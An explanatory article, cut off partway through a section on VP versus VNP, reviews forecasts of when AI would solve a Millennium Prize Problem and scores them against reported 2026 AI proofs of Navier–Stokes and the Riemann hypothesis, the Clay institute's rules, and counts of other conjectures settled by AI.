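Forecasters of when AI would solve a famous open problem usually chose the Millennium Prize Problems, because the list is short and fixed, each problem has an official description, and the Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether somebody has solved one. Between 2020 and the middle of 2026, forecasting sites, a panel of experts and the head of an AI company all made predictions about these problems. AI solved two of them in the autumn of 2026, ten weeks apart. Most of the forecast questions still have no official answer, because the institute's procedure takes years.

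### The forecasts and their wording

The oldest question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), appeared on Metaculus on 14 August 2020. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 230 people was 38%.

The Metaculus question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counted solutions by anyone. It had closed to new forecasts by January 2025, when the combined forecast of 182 people was 58%. That month, 75 people gave a 0.8% chance on another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025.

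Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the strictest wording. The AI must solve a problem, or show that it is undecidable, while "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. In June 2026 the median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Seven months earlier the median had been June 2035, but there were 20 forecasters or fewer each time, so the shift means little.

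The Manifold market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in December 2025. It resolves NO if anyone else publishes a valid proof first.

The largest set of expert forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Respondents gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy think tanks. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote some of the panel's work, explained his answers in the institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress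 Forecasts*.

Many of the panel's members were thinking of a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Later press reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
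| By January 2025 | Metaculus, 182 people | Anyone solves another prize problem before 2028 | 58% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus, 75 people | AI solves one before July 2025 | 0.8% |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind and mathematicians solve one | 12 to 18 months |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP, 277 experts | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
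| Published after November 2025 | Dan Mayland | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 230 people | AI solves the next one to fall | 38% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 61 people | Anyone solves the next one | Median September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people | Anyone solves Yang–Mills | Median May 2052 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
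| December 2025 | Manifold | OpenAI is first to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 5% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, 17 people | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |

Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. A median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis corresponds to about a 2% chance each year that anyone proves it, but Manifold's traders gave a 5% chance that one company would prove it within about a year. The likely reason is again that correcting such a price ties up traders' money for little gain.

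The 38% for AI combines the chance that somebody solves a problem in time with the chance that the solver is AI. Metaculus scheduled that question to resolve at the end of 2034, and the people forecasting the next solution by anyone gave roughly a 70% chance of one by then. If the AI question resolves NO when nobody has solved a problem, the two forecasts together imply that AI would be the solver in slightly more than half of the cases where somebody solves one by the deadline.

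### What a 1% rate gave for "before 2028"

Six Millennium Prize Problems were open when people forecast whether somebody would solve another before 2028. If each has an independent 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance of at least one solution in *n* years is 1 − 0.99^(6*n*). The value of *n* depends on when the forecasters answered. Metaculus began in 2015, so the question can have covered at most about twelve years, and somebody who answered just before January 2025 had three years left to forecast. The table also uses the 0.59% a year that AI Impacts estimated from its list of conjectures.

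| Forecast made at the start of | Years to the end of 2027 | Chance at 1% a year | Chance at 0.59% a year | Yearly rate needed for 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12 | 52% | 35% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 8 | 38% | 25% | 1.8% |
| 2025 | 3 | 17% | 10% | 4.7% |

The 58% forecast is higher than the base rate in every row. For somebody answering in January 2025, it was about 3.5 times the base rate, which makes sense only if they expected AI or some recent advance to speed up progress. They would have been right, since a solution arrived in September 2026. The 58% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.70 for the base rate of 17%.

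Those scores assume that "solved" means a correct proof exists. If it means the Clay institute has awarded a prize, the question will resolve NO, because no prize for the 2026 proofs is possible before late 2028. The crowd's 58% would then score 0.34 and the base rate 0.03, so the base rate, rather than the crowd, would have done better.

### Why the panel disagreed

The median expert and the median superforecaster put the chance by 2030 at almost the same level, 20.4% and 20.5%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters had expected much less of AI in mathematics than domain experts did. The experts' forecasts varied widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 30% to 81%, while the most confident tenth gave 95% or more and the least confident tenth gave 10% or less.

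LEAP asked forecasters for their reasons. Those with high forecasts often cited Hassabis and treated his remark as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly either did not mention it or dismissed company announcements in general. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that the world was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

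The two camps also interpreted the same test results differently. People with high forecasts pointed to the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 and progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and expected the trend to continue. A mathematician with a low forecast replied that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas prize problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Others noted that AI systems were solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

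People with low forecasts thought the prize problems needed new concepts, and that language models recombine what they have seen. Several said the problems would take a new kind of system, perhaps one that combined neural networks with explicit logical rules. One argued that AI companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers to problems that people can already check, which might bring a model up to the level of the best humans but not past it. People with high forecasts answered that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, and that slightly better language models, with Lean and human partners, would be enough. Events in 2026 favoured them on this point. Claude, which worked on the Riemann proof, is a large language model, and OpenAI used thousands of copies of a language model on Navier–Stokes.

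The low camp's favourite number was that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. It supports less pessimism than they drew from it. From May 2000 to the survey, the Poincaré conjecture stood open for two and a half years and the other six for about 25 years each. That is one solution in 154 problem-years, or 0.65% a year for each problem. With six problems left, the chance of at least one more solution follows:

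| By the end of | Chance at 0.65% a year per problem | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 45% | 60% |

The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match the chance of a solution by anybody, estimated from the prize's record. The experts were forecasting only solutions with substantial help from AI, so they must have expected AI to take part in most serious attempts. But they do not seem to have expected it to make a solution much more likely before 2030. The estimate from the record is very uncertain because it rests on one solution, which is compatible with any yearly rate from about 0.02% to 3.6%. At the top of that range, the chance of a solution by 2030 would be about 69%.

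### One forecaster's reasoning, step by step

Mayland weighed these considerations carefully to reach his answers of 2%, 40% and 80%. He began with the vague phrase "substantially assist". The panel's organisers had defined it to mean that five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". He also allowed for the possibility that other people might read the phrase more loosely.

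He then looked up what "solved" meant and found that the Clay institute had to recognize the solution. Its most important rule was a two-year wait after publication, so a solution could count by the end of 2027 only if a journal published it before the end of 2025 and the institute approved it almost as soon as the two years were over. He called this chance negligible and lowered his forecast to 2%. Forecasters can improve their Brier scores by going close to zero when a rule makes an event nearly impossible, and Mayland said that finding such a detail was "super satisfying".

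He rejected one solution in 25 years as the base rate. The problems had existed for about a century on average, and he took the single solution in that time as a sign of slow progress. Counting the years before 2000 is a mistake that biases the rate downwards. The Clay institute chose its problems in 2000 from those that were still open, so a problem solved in 1950 could not be on the list, and the earlier years could not contain any solutions. Seven problems at a hundred years each would give a rate of about 0.14% a year for each problem, and less than a 5% chance of another solution by the end of 2030.

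The base rate had little influence on him. He wasn't sure how much the test results meant, though he thought FrontierMath's hardest tier was closer to the prize problems than the Olympiad was. He reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century might not be hard for a machine in the same way.

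Hassabis's remark influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Mayland had to judge how far to trust Hassabis, and he decided to give the remark real weight. For 2040, he relied on a general expectation that AI would be extremely powerful by then.

Finally, he considered why he might be wrong. He might have believed too much of the excitement about AI, or underestimated AI because the problems looked so hard to him. He thought the second error was more likely, since the tools DeepMind was using would only improve.

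Because of the two-year wait, his 40% for 2030 implies at least a 40% chance that a journal would publish a solution by the end of 2028. Likewise, the median expert's 10% for 2027 implies at least a 10% chance of publication by the end of 2025, three and a half months after the survey ended in mid-September. Few experts can have believed that. Most of them were probably forecasting when an AI would produce a solution, which was not what the survey asked.

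### August 2026: two thirds of the zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. On 10 August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2% (*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026).

The result was a by-product of Claude's work on the hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Most of his later messages were encouragement. The successful argument sets up a quadratic form, a kind of generalised sum of squares, in which zeros on the line contribute positive terms and zeros off the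 line negative ones. It then uses two averages, which can be calculated from the prime numbers, to bound the number of independent terms. Much of the argument rests on recent work by four number theorists and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* opened with the statement that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard of Oxford, a specialist in prime numbers, saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because it can leave out infinitely many cases. For example, the share of whole numbers up to *N* that are not perfect squares approaches 100% as *N* grows, yet there are infinitely many squares.

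The proof of the hypothesis came 102 days later. Maynard's remark was about the method in the paper, and it may well have been right, since nobody has shown that the November proof depended on that method. Anyone who took it as a sign that a proof was far away was wrong. Maynard had also said that the problem of the zeros needed "a new real idea" and that AI seemed to have supplied one. This was more useful for forecasting because it was evidence of the system's ability, and the system could move on to other ideas.

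### September 2026: Navier–Stokes

On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It had a new internal model, in training since late August, that was much better at mathematics than its released ones. The rumours and the model's abilities led the company to try the model on all the open prize problems and a few others, according to its account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

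OpenAI began with about 100 copies of the model working as agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000. The agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, after about 88 hours, and a Lean proof took another 17 hours. The work on that problem cost millions of dollars and used about 130 billion tokens (word fragments written by the model), roughly 4,000 times the 31 million used for Claude's result on the zeros. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the solution on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important AI proof to date, by a significant margin.

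The proof shows that the equations can break down. A smooth outside force sets a fluid moving from rest, and the fluid's total energy stays finite. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its core shrinks and spins faster until, after a finite time, the fluid's speed becomes infinite at a point. No real fluid reaches infinite speed, so the result is about the limits of the equations.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts. The other two ask for an example of a breakdown and allow an outside force. OpenAI's system established both breakdown versions. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) treats an answer in either direction as a possible solution. Many people, though, would take the problem to be whether a smooth flow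 can break down without an outside force, and OpenAI's proof left that open.

The dispute over credit began the evening before the announcement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster said OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and did not get an answer. He said he was not making an accusation.

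Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports a reply from Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, who denied that the pair's prompts or proofs had gone into OpenAI's prompts. He said the model had solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, by a completely different route, but had followed a method similar to theirs on Navier–Stokes. That method, called forcing, comes from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Before the announcement, it had offered to wait until Buckmaster published, or to let him write the paper on its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

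The dispute hardly affects whether AI solved the problem, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI and had not announced a solution to Navier–Stokes. It does affect how to interpret the date, since a rumour led OpenAI to run its attempt in the first week of September. Without the rumour, the company might have tried weeks or months later, and Buckmaster and Alpöge might have solved the problem first. Trends in AI ability can help forecast when a solution becomes possible, but not when somebody will decide to spend millions of dollars looking for one.

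### November 2026: Riemann, and a fluid left to itself

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form, and the Lean community certified it a day later. In a statement quoted in Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude". By his account, he began in an easier setting and then steered the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Yates compared the event to Move 37, the unexpected move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

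On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with heavy help from AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Terence Tao described it in his blog post on the day's results. The proof answered the question that OpenAI's proof had left open for ten weeks. For scoring forecasts, the date of the solution is 8 September under the official description, or 20 November for the unforced question. The choice of date doesn't affect any forecast in the table, but it would have affected a question with a deadline in October 2026.

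Alessandro Masullo released a rival proof, written without AI, on the same day. Ravi Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the reported problems in it before anyone could accept it (IANS, 2026). If the proof had been correct and had come out a few weeks earlier, a human would have solved one of the two problems, and a question such as "Will AI be first to prove the Riemann hypothesis?" would have resolved NO even though AI could prove it that year.

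### Proofs that do not yet count

The Clay institute's rules are stricter than the usual short summary of them. It can consider a solution only if all of the following hold:

- A refereed journal of worldwide standing has published it, with named editors and a published refereeing process.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it, which the institute judges from the articles, conferences and awards that discuss it.
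- It answers the official description of the problem.

After that, the institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed study. If so, a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, examines the solution and reports on it. The institute awarded Perelman the prize more than seven years after his proof appeared online. At that pace, a prize for Navier–Stokes would come around the beginning of 2034.

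The Clay Mathematics Institute can change any of its rules, and it can relax its conditions on the journal if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the process as "deliberately unhurried". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the rules date from a time when formal proof checking was far less developed. It still upheld their principles, which it gave as correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

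The Riemann proof has further to go than the Navier–Stokes one. Alpöge released only Lean code and a four-page note, so there is no full paper for a journal to referee, and the two years cannot start until somebody writes one. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released a written proof that a journal can referee, along with the Lean version.

Deciding who deserves credit could cause further delay. Under the rules, a prize goes to one person or several, and the institute looks closely at whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that others published earlier. It may name those people in the citation or give them a share, and they could include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the institute cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing, and it will reconsider only two years after new information appears. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize, but this may not matter because the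 institute accepts no submissions and relies on what it sees in the literature.

Forecast questions add conditions of their own. The table shows how the two solutions stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| A computer has checked a proof | Yes | Yes |
| AI "substantially assisted" | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AI was "operating independently" | Probably, though people chose the problem and ran the agents | No, because Alpöge guided the search |
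| Peer-reviewed journal has published the proof | None announced | No paper to publish |
| Clay prize | At least two years after publication | At least two years after publication |

The phrase "operating independently" rules out the greater achievement and probably allows the lesser one. Its application is debatable even for Navier–Stokes, since Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but also as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The test for "substantially assist" would require five mathematicians to say whether the AI's part could have come about without AI, which nobody can observe. LEAP respondents with high forecasts tended to count any real speeding-up of research by AI, while those with low forecasts held to the strict test, so they disagreed partly about what the question meant.

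### How the forecasts scored

The next table gives two scores for each forecast. The middle column shows the score if a checked proof counts as a solution, and the last column shows the score under the question's own rules, where these are known.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if a checked proof counts | Brier score under the question's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, another solved before 2028 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.34 if it needs a prize |
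| Metaculus, AI before July 2025 | 0.8% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| LEAP experts, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| LEAP experts, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | Open |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | Open |
| isinlor's question, next one solved by AI | 38% | 0.38 | 0.38 if the institute recognises OpenAI's proof first |
| Manifold, OpenAI first to settle Riemann before 2027 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

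Mayland's 2% is the clearest example of a forecast that was right under the rules even though an AI solved a prize problem. The solution came 16 months before the deadline, but his forecast will still get a nearly perfect score. It would be unfair to say he was wrong about AI's chances of solving a problem, because his 40% for 2030 already assumed that a solution would probably have to exist by 2028. The experts' 10% will score worse under the rules, and it was also far too low as a forecast of the solution itself.

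Manifold's traders scored well for a different reason. They gave OpenAI a 5% chance of being first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic's mathematician was first. The score doesn't measure whether they expected any AI to prove it within the year. A price of 5% on that broader event would have scored 0.90.

Comparing Mayland with the median expert over all three of their dates shows how much the official outcome matters.

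| When the official answer becomes YES | Median expert, average Brier score | Mayland, average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, if a checked proof were enough | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 2029 or 2030 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Between 2031 and 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Mayland does better or about equally well in each case, but the three dates all concern the same event, so they count as one result.

Metaculus forecasters' median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031, five years late, and they had put only a 25% chance on one before October 2028. Their median date for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years late. A week before the proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted an expected date of 2035. If the same people had made both forecasts, they would have moved their date 24 years earlier in twelve months and still been nine years late.

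Hassabis's forecast came closest. His "year or year and a half" ended in July 2026 at the latest, and two months later AI solved the problem he was reportedly talking about. He was wrong about his own company, because OpenAI solved it first, but he was nearly right about when AI would be able to do it. The median expert's figures do not imply an even chance until around 2037. One accurate remark does not show that company heads are good forecasters in general, and people remember the remarks that came true. But Hassabis knew how far his own team had got, and forecasters who dismissed everything from AI companies ignored that information.

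Inside knowledge did not always improve forecasts. Anthropic's staff had access to the unreleased Claude in August but did not expect its method to lead to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's researchers started their agents on 1 September without expecting them to solve any of the problems, and had a solution to one four days later.

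## The rate of solutions in 2026 and the outlook for P versus NP

AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks apart, leaving four Millennium Prize Problems open, including P versus NP. Any forecast for P versus NP now depends on whether 2026 was a lucky year or the yearly chance of a solution has gone up.

### Two prize problems in one year

Six prize problems were open at the start of 2026. Suppose each had a 1% chance of being solved during the year, independently of the others. The chance that all six stayed open was 0.99^6, or 94.15%. The chance that exactly one was solved was 6 × 0.01 × 0.99^5, or 5.71%. The chance that two or more were solved was 0.146%, or 1 in 685.

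| Yearly chance for each problem | Chance of two or more solutions in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.59%, from the AI Impacts survival curve | 0.05% |
| 1%, from Hisano and Sornette | 0.15% |
| 3.6%, the highest rate that fits the prize's record up to 2025 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 33% | 65% |

Two solutions in 2026 are less surprising than the 1 in 685 figure suggests, because nobody picked that year in advance. The chance of two solutions in at least one of the 26 calendar years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes was about 3.7%.

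The calculation also assumes that the six problems are solved independently. Suppose instead that one year in twenty brings a breakthrough that raises each problem's chance of being solved that year to 15%, and that the chance in an ordinary year is about 0.26%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of two or more solutions in a year is now 1.1%, nearly eight times as high as under independence. If this explains 2026, then the rate jumped that year, and the remaining question is how long it will stay high.

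Two solutions in a year are 78 times as likely if each problem has a 10% chance of being solved that year than if each has a 1% chance. A forecaster who began 2026 thinking there was a 5% chance of a jump to the higher rate, and otherwise expected the lower one, should have ended the year about 80% sure of the jump.

The list of 206 conjectures that Nuño Sempere drew up in 2022 allows a larger test. At 1% a year, about two of them should be settled each year. AI settled at least thirteen well-known conjectures in the year to December 2026. If all thirteen were on the list and the solutions were independent, the chance of that many at the old rate was about 1 in 3.5 million. If only six were on it, the chance of six or more was 2%. So the old rate doesn't describe 2026 for famous conjectures in general. It is harder to say whether the new rate applies to any particular conjecture.

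### Counting the smaller problems

Modest results far outnumbered the famous ones. One public catalogue combines full solutions of Erdős problems (questions posed by Paul Erdős), taken from a list that Terence Tao keeps, with other open problems that AI solved or helped to solve. Its first entry dates from 20 July 2025.

| Period | Problems added | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July to December 2025 | 14 | 0.6 |
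| January to March 2026 | 52 | 4 |
| April to June 2026 | 192 | 15 |
| 1 July to about 9 August 2026 | 252 | 44 |

The weekly number roughly tripled or more from each period to the next. Some of that growth may not be real, because the catalogue opened only in July 2026 and people who submit results probably look hardest for recent ones. The weekly number also includes work that people led and for which AI supplied a lemma or a search program.

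Most of the entries are obscure, but AI was solving more important problems as well as more of them. The catalogue scores each problem from 0 to 100 for how much mathematicians cared about it before anyone solved it, with the Riemann hypothesis at 100 and a typical Erdős problem at 10. The highest score among solved problems was 40 in May 2026, for Erdős's conjecture about equal distances in the plane. In July it rose to 55, when GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture about networks, and then to 65, for the Jacobian conjecture. Navier–Stokes scores 85 to 90.

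In August OpenAI published ten proofs by an unreleased model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection, and none of the problems had seen progress on its main question for at least ten years. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a proof that random choices do not help computers with very little memory, and a method for multiplying matrices that is faster in principle. The next day Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

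Mathematicians now use AI so much that it is becoming harder to separate human solutions from machine solutions. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Future counts of conjectures settled "by people" may include few that people settled without AI.

### How many attempts failed

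Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate a success rate for the August proofs, because OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Ten successes in twelve attempts would support a very different forecast from ten in a thousand.

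For its October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release had 372 results, so the success rate is at most 9.3%. The true rate is lower because some of those results are substantial progress rather than full solutions.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved | Failures per success |
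|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent on Erdős problems, before August 2026 | 353 | 9 | 38 |
| OpenAI's model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | at most 372 | 10 or more |

The two rows differ in how the problems were chosen as well as in the ability of the models, since the Google problems were a fixed public set and OpenAI chose its own. A company that wants results will choose problems that look ready to be solved, so its success rate will be higher than the rate for problems in general.

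On the other hand, the effort per problem was small. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took a fraction of the computing that OpenAI had spent on Navier–Stokes. Thousands of agents working for days would presumably have solved some of the 3,600 or so problems that remained unsolved.

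Nine per cent is also not a yearly rate, because the same model would do worse on a second pass, having already solved the problems that were easiest for it. Without better models, a burst of solutions would have been followed by a return to near the old rate, but that did not happen in 2026. In October OpenAI published the faster multiplication method, and seven weeks later it proved that no method can be faster, a kind of result that specialists had thought far harder. Each new model seems able to solve another share of the remaining problems, so the yearly rate depends on how long the models keep improving and how long companies keep paying for the attempts.

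The Navier–Stokes solution reportedly cost around $15 million, according to Computational Complexity, the blog William Gasarch shares with Fortnow. Gasarch doubts that mathematicians who want open problems solved are much of a market. He adds that if AI has not solved a problem after ten years, this would not show that known techniques are inadequate, since AI companies may have stopped trying.

The timing of a solution also depends on when somebody asks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, after OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of nonsofic groups (infinite systems of symmetries that no finite shuffles can approximate), two models already on sale proved it too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. People had access to those models before August but had not asked the question, or not asked it well. Part of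 the jump in 2026 may therefore come from a backlog of questions that earlier models could have answered.

Epoch AI has tried to assemble a fair set of open problems for measuring how often AI solves them. In January 2026 it released a pilot benchmark of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve and whose solutions a program could check. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, no one had solved any of them at the time, according to its *FrontierMath*. The full version followed in July, with an editorial board of mathematicians to grade the problems by importance. Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run and tools for programming and searching the web. A problem counts as solved only when a mathematician has confirmed the solution, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

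Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a second set of problems, released in September. It has 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean on a fixed budget. At a rate of 1% a year, people would be expected to settle fewer than one of the 68 in a year, with about a 3% chance of settling three or more. A handful of solutions would show a faster rate on problems that no AI company chose.

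Neither benchmark can show how an AI will do on a problem unlike those it contains, because difficulty for AI only loosely matches difficulty for people. Erdős asked how few different distances *n* points can have. By 2010, mathematicians had nearly settled the question for points in the plane. Their bounds in three or more dimensions were further from his conjecture, but OpenAI's model proved it there while the small gap in the plane remained. A problem's age and fame are also poor guides to how hard it is for AI. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was 167 years old, while the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, 80 years younger, stayed open. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in January that AI's mathematical abilities could be "jagged" for a long time, strong on some problems and weak on others that look similar.

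### Experts score themselves

Gasarch and Fortnow have made public predictions for years, and in 2026 they reviewed several of them. In January 2026 Gasarch thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. If he meant an even chance within 15 years at a constant rate, his forecast implied about a 3.4% chance of a proof by the end of September. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September. The forecast's logarithmic score is 4.9 bits, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad gold.

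His one correct forecast for the conjecture, from 2016, came true in the last few months of the period it covered, through a method he had not imagined when he made it. It also shows why a good record in years of slow progress is little guarantee that later forecasts will be right.

In May 2026, after the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture, Gasarch suggested that such results might stay rare. He thought it was unusual for a problem to need only a counterexample, use known mathematics and also be interesting. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) admits that this "did not age well". He now suspects that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics, in which case that condition would rule out hardly anything.

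The same post records a conversation on 1 September in which Fortnow was surprised that Gasarch had not written about OpenAI's ten proofs. Gasarch said he would wait until AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Fortnow replied that this might not be for a while, and Gasarch agreed. Four days later OpenAI's agents had a solution to Navier–Stokes, which the company announced on 8 September. Neither man gave a probability, but both knew the field well and had already seen the August results.

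After the October release, Gasarch included these five questions in a list in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026).

| Question | What people knew | What OpenAI's model proved | Lean proof by 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many colours does the plane need if points one unit apart must differ? | 5, 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 | Yes |
| If the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, does the set contain evenly spaced runs of every length? | Yes for runs of three | Yes for every length | Yes |
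| How far must one count before any colouring with *r* colours contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour? | At least about *r*^(*k*−1) | A bound that grows faster than any exponential in *k* | Yes |
| How few distances can *n* points have in *d* dimensions, for *d* of 3 or more? | Somewhat less than *n*^(2/*d*) at the lowest | *n*^(2/*d*), up to a constant factor | No |
| Can an algorithm tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions? | Unknown | No | No |

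Gasarch thought the result on evenly spaced runs was the most impressive. He had expected that people might one day manage runs of four, but nothing longer. The method behind the colouring result surprised him. The model proved that any colouring with five colours could be turned into a smoother kind of colouring, and that no such smoother colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied related colourings for decades but had not used them this way. The earlier proof that four colours are not enough used a network of 1,581 points, which another researcher later cut to 509, and Gasarch had assumed that the model searched for a larger network.

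A list of surprises is a biased sample because it leaves out the conjectures that Gasarch didn't expect to see proved and that remain unproved. There must be many of these, since OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of its problems. The list is good evidence that his sense of which problems were hopeless was unreliable, but it can't show how often he was wrong.

In 2022, Fortnow wrote that computers were a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and verifying the proofs. On 4 November, in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) said that he "failed to imagine" AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except for P versus NP, which he believes needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

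### VP versus VNP

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and later that day OpenAI released another. Both came with Lean code. Specialists had seen this conjecture as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, pick one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply the numbers you picked. The permanent is the sum of these products over every way of picking, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them.

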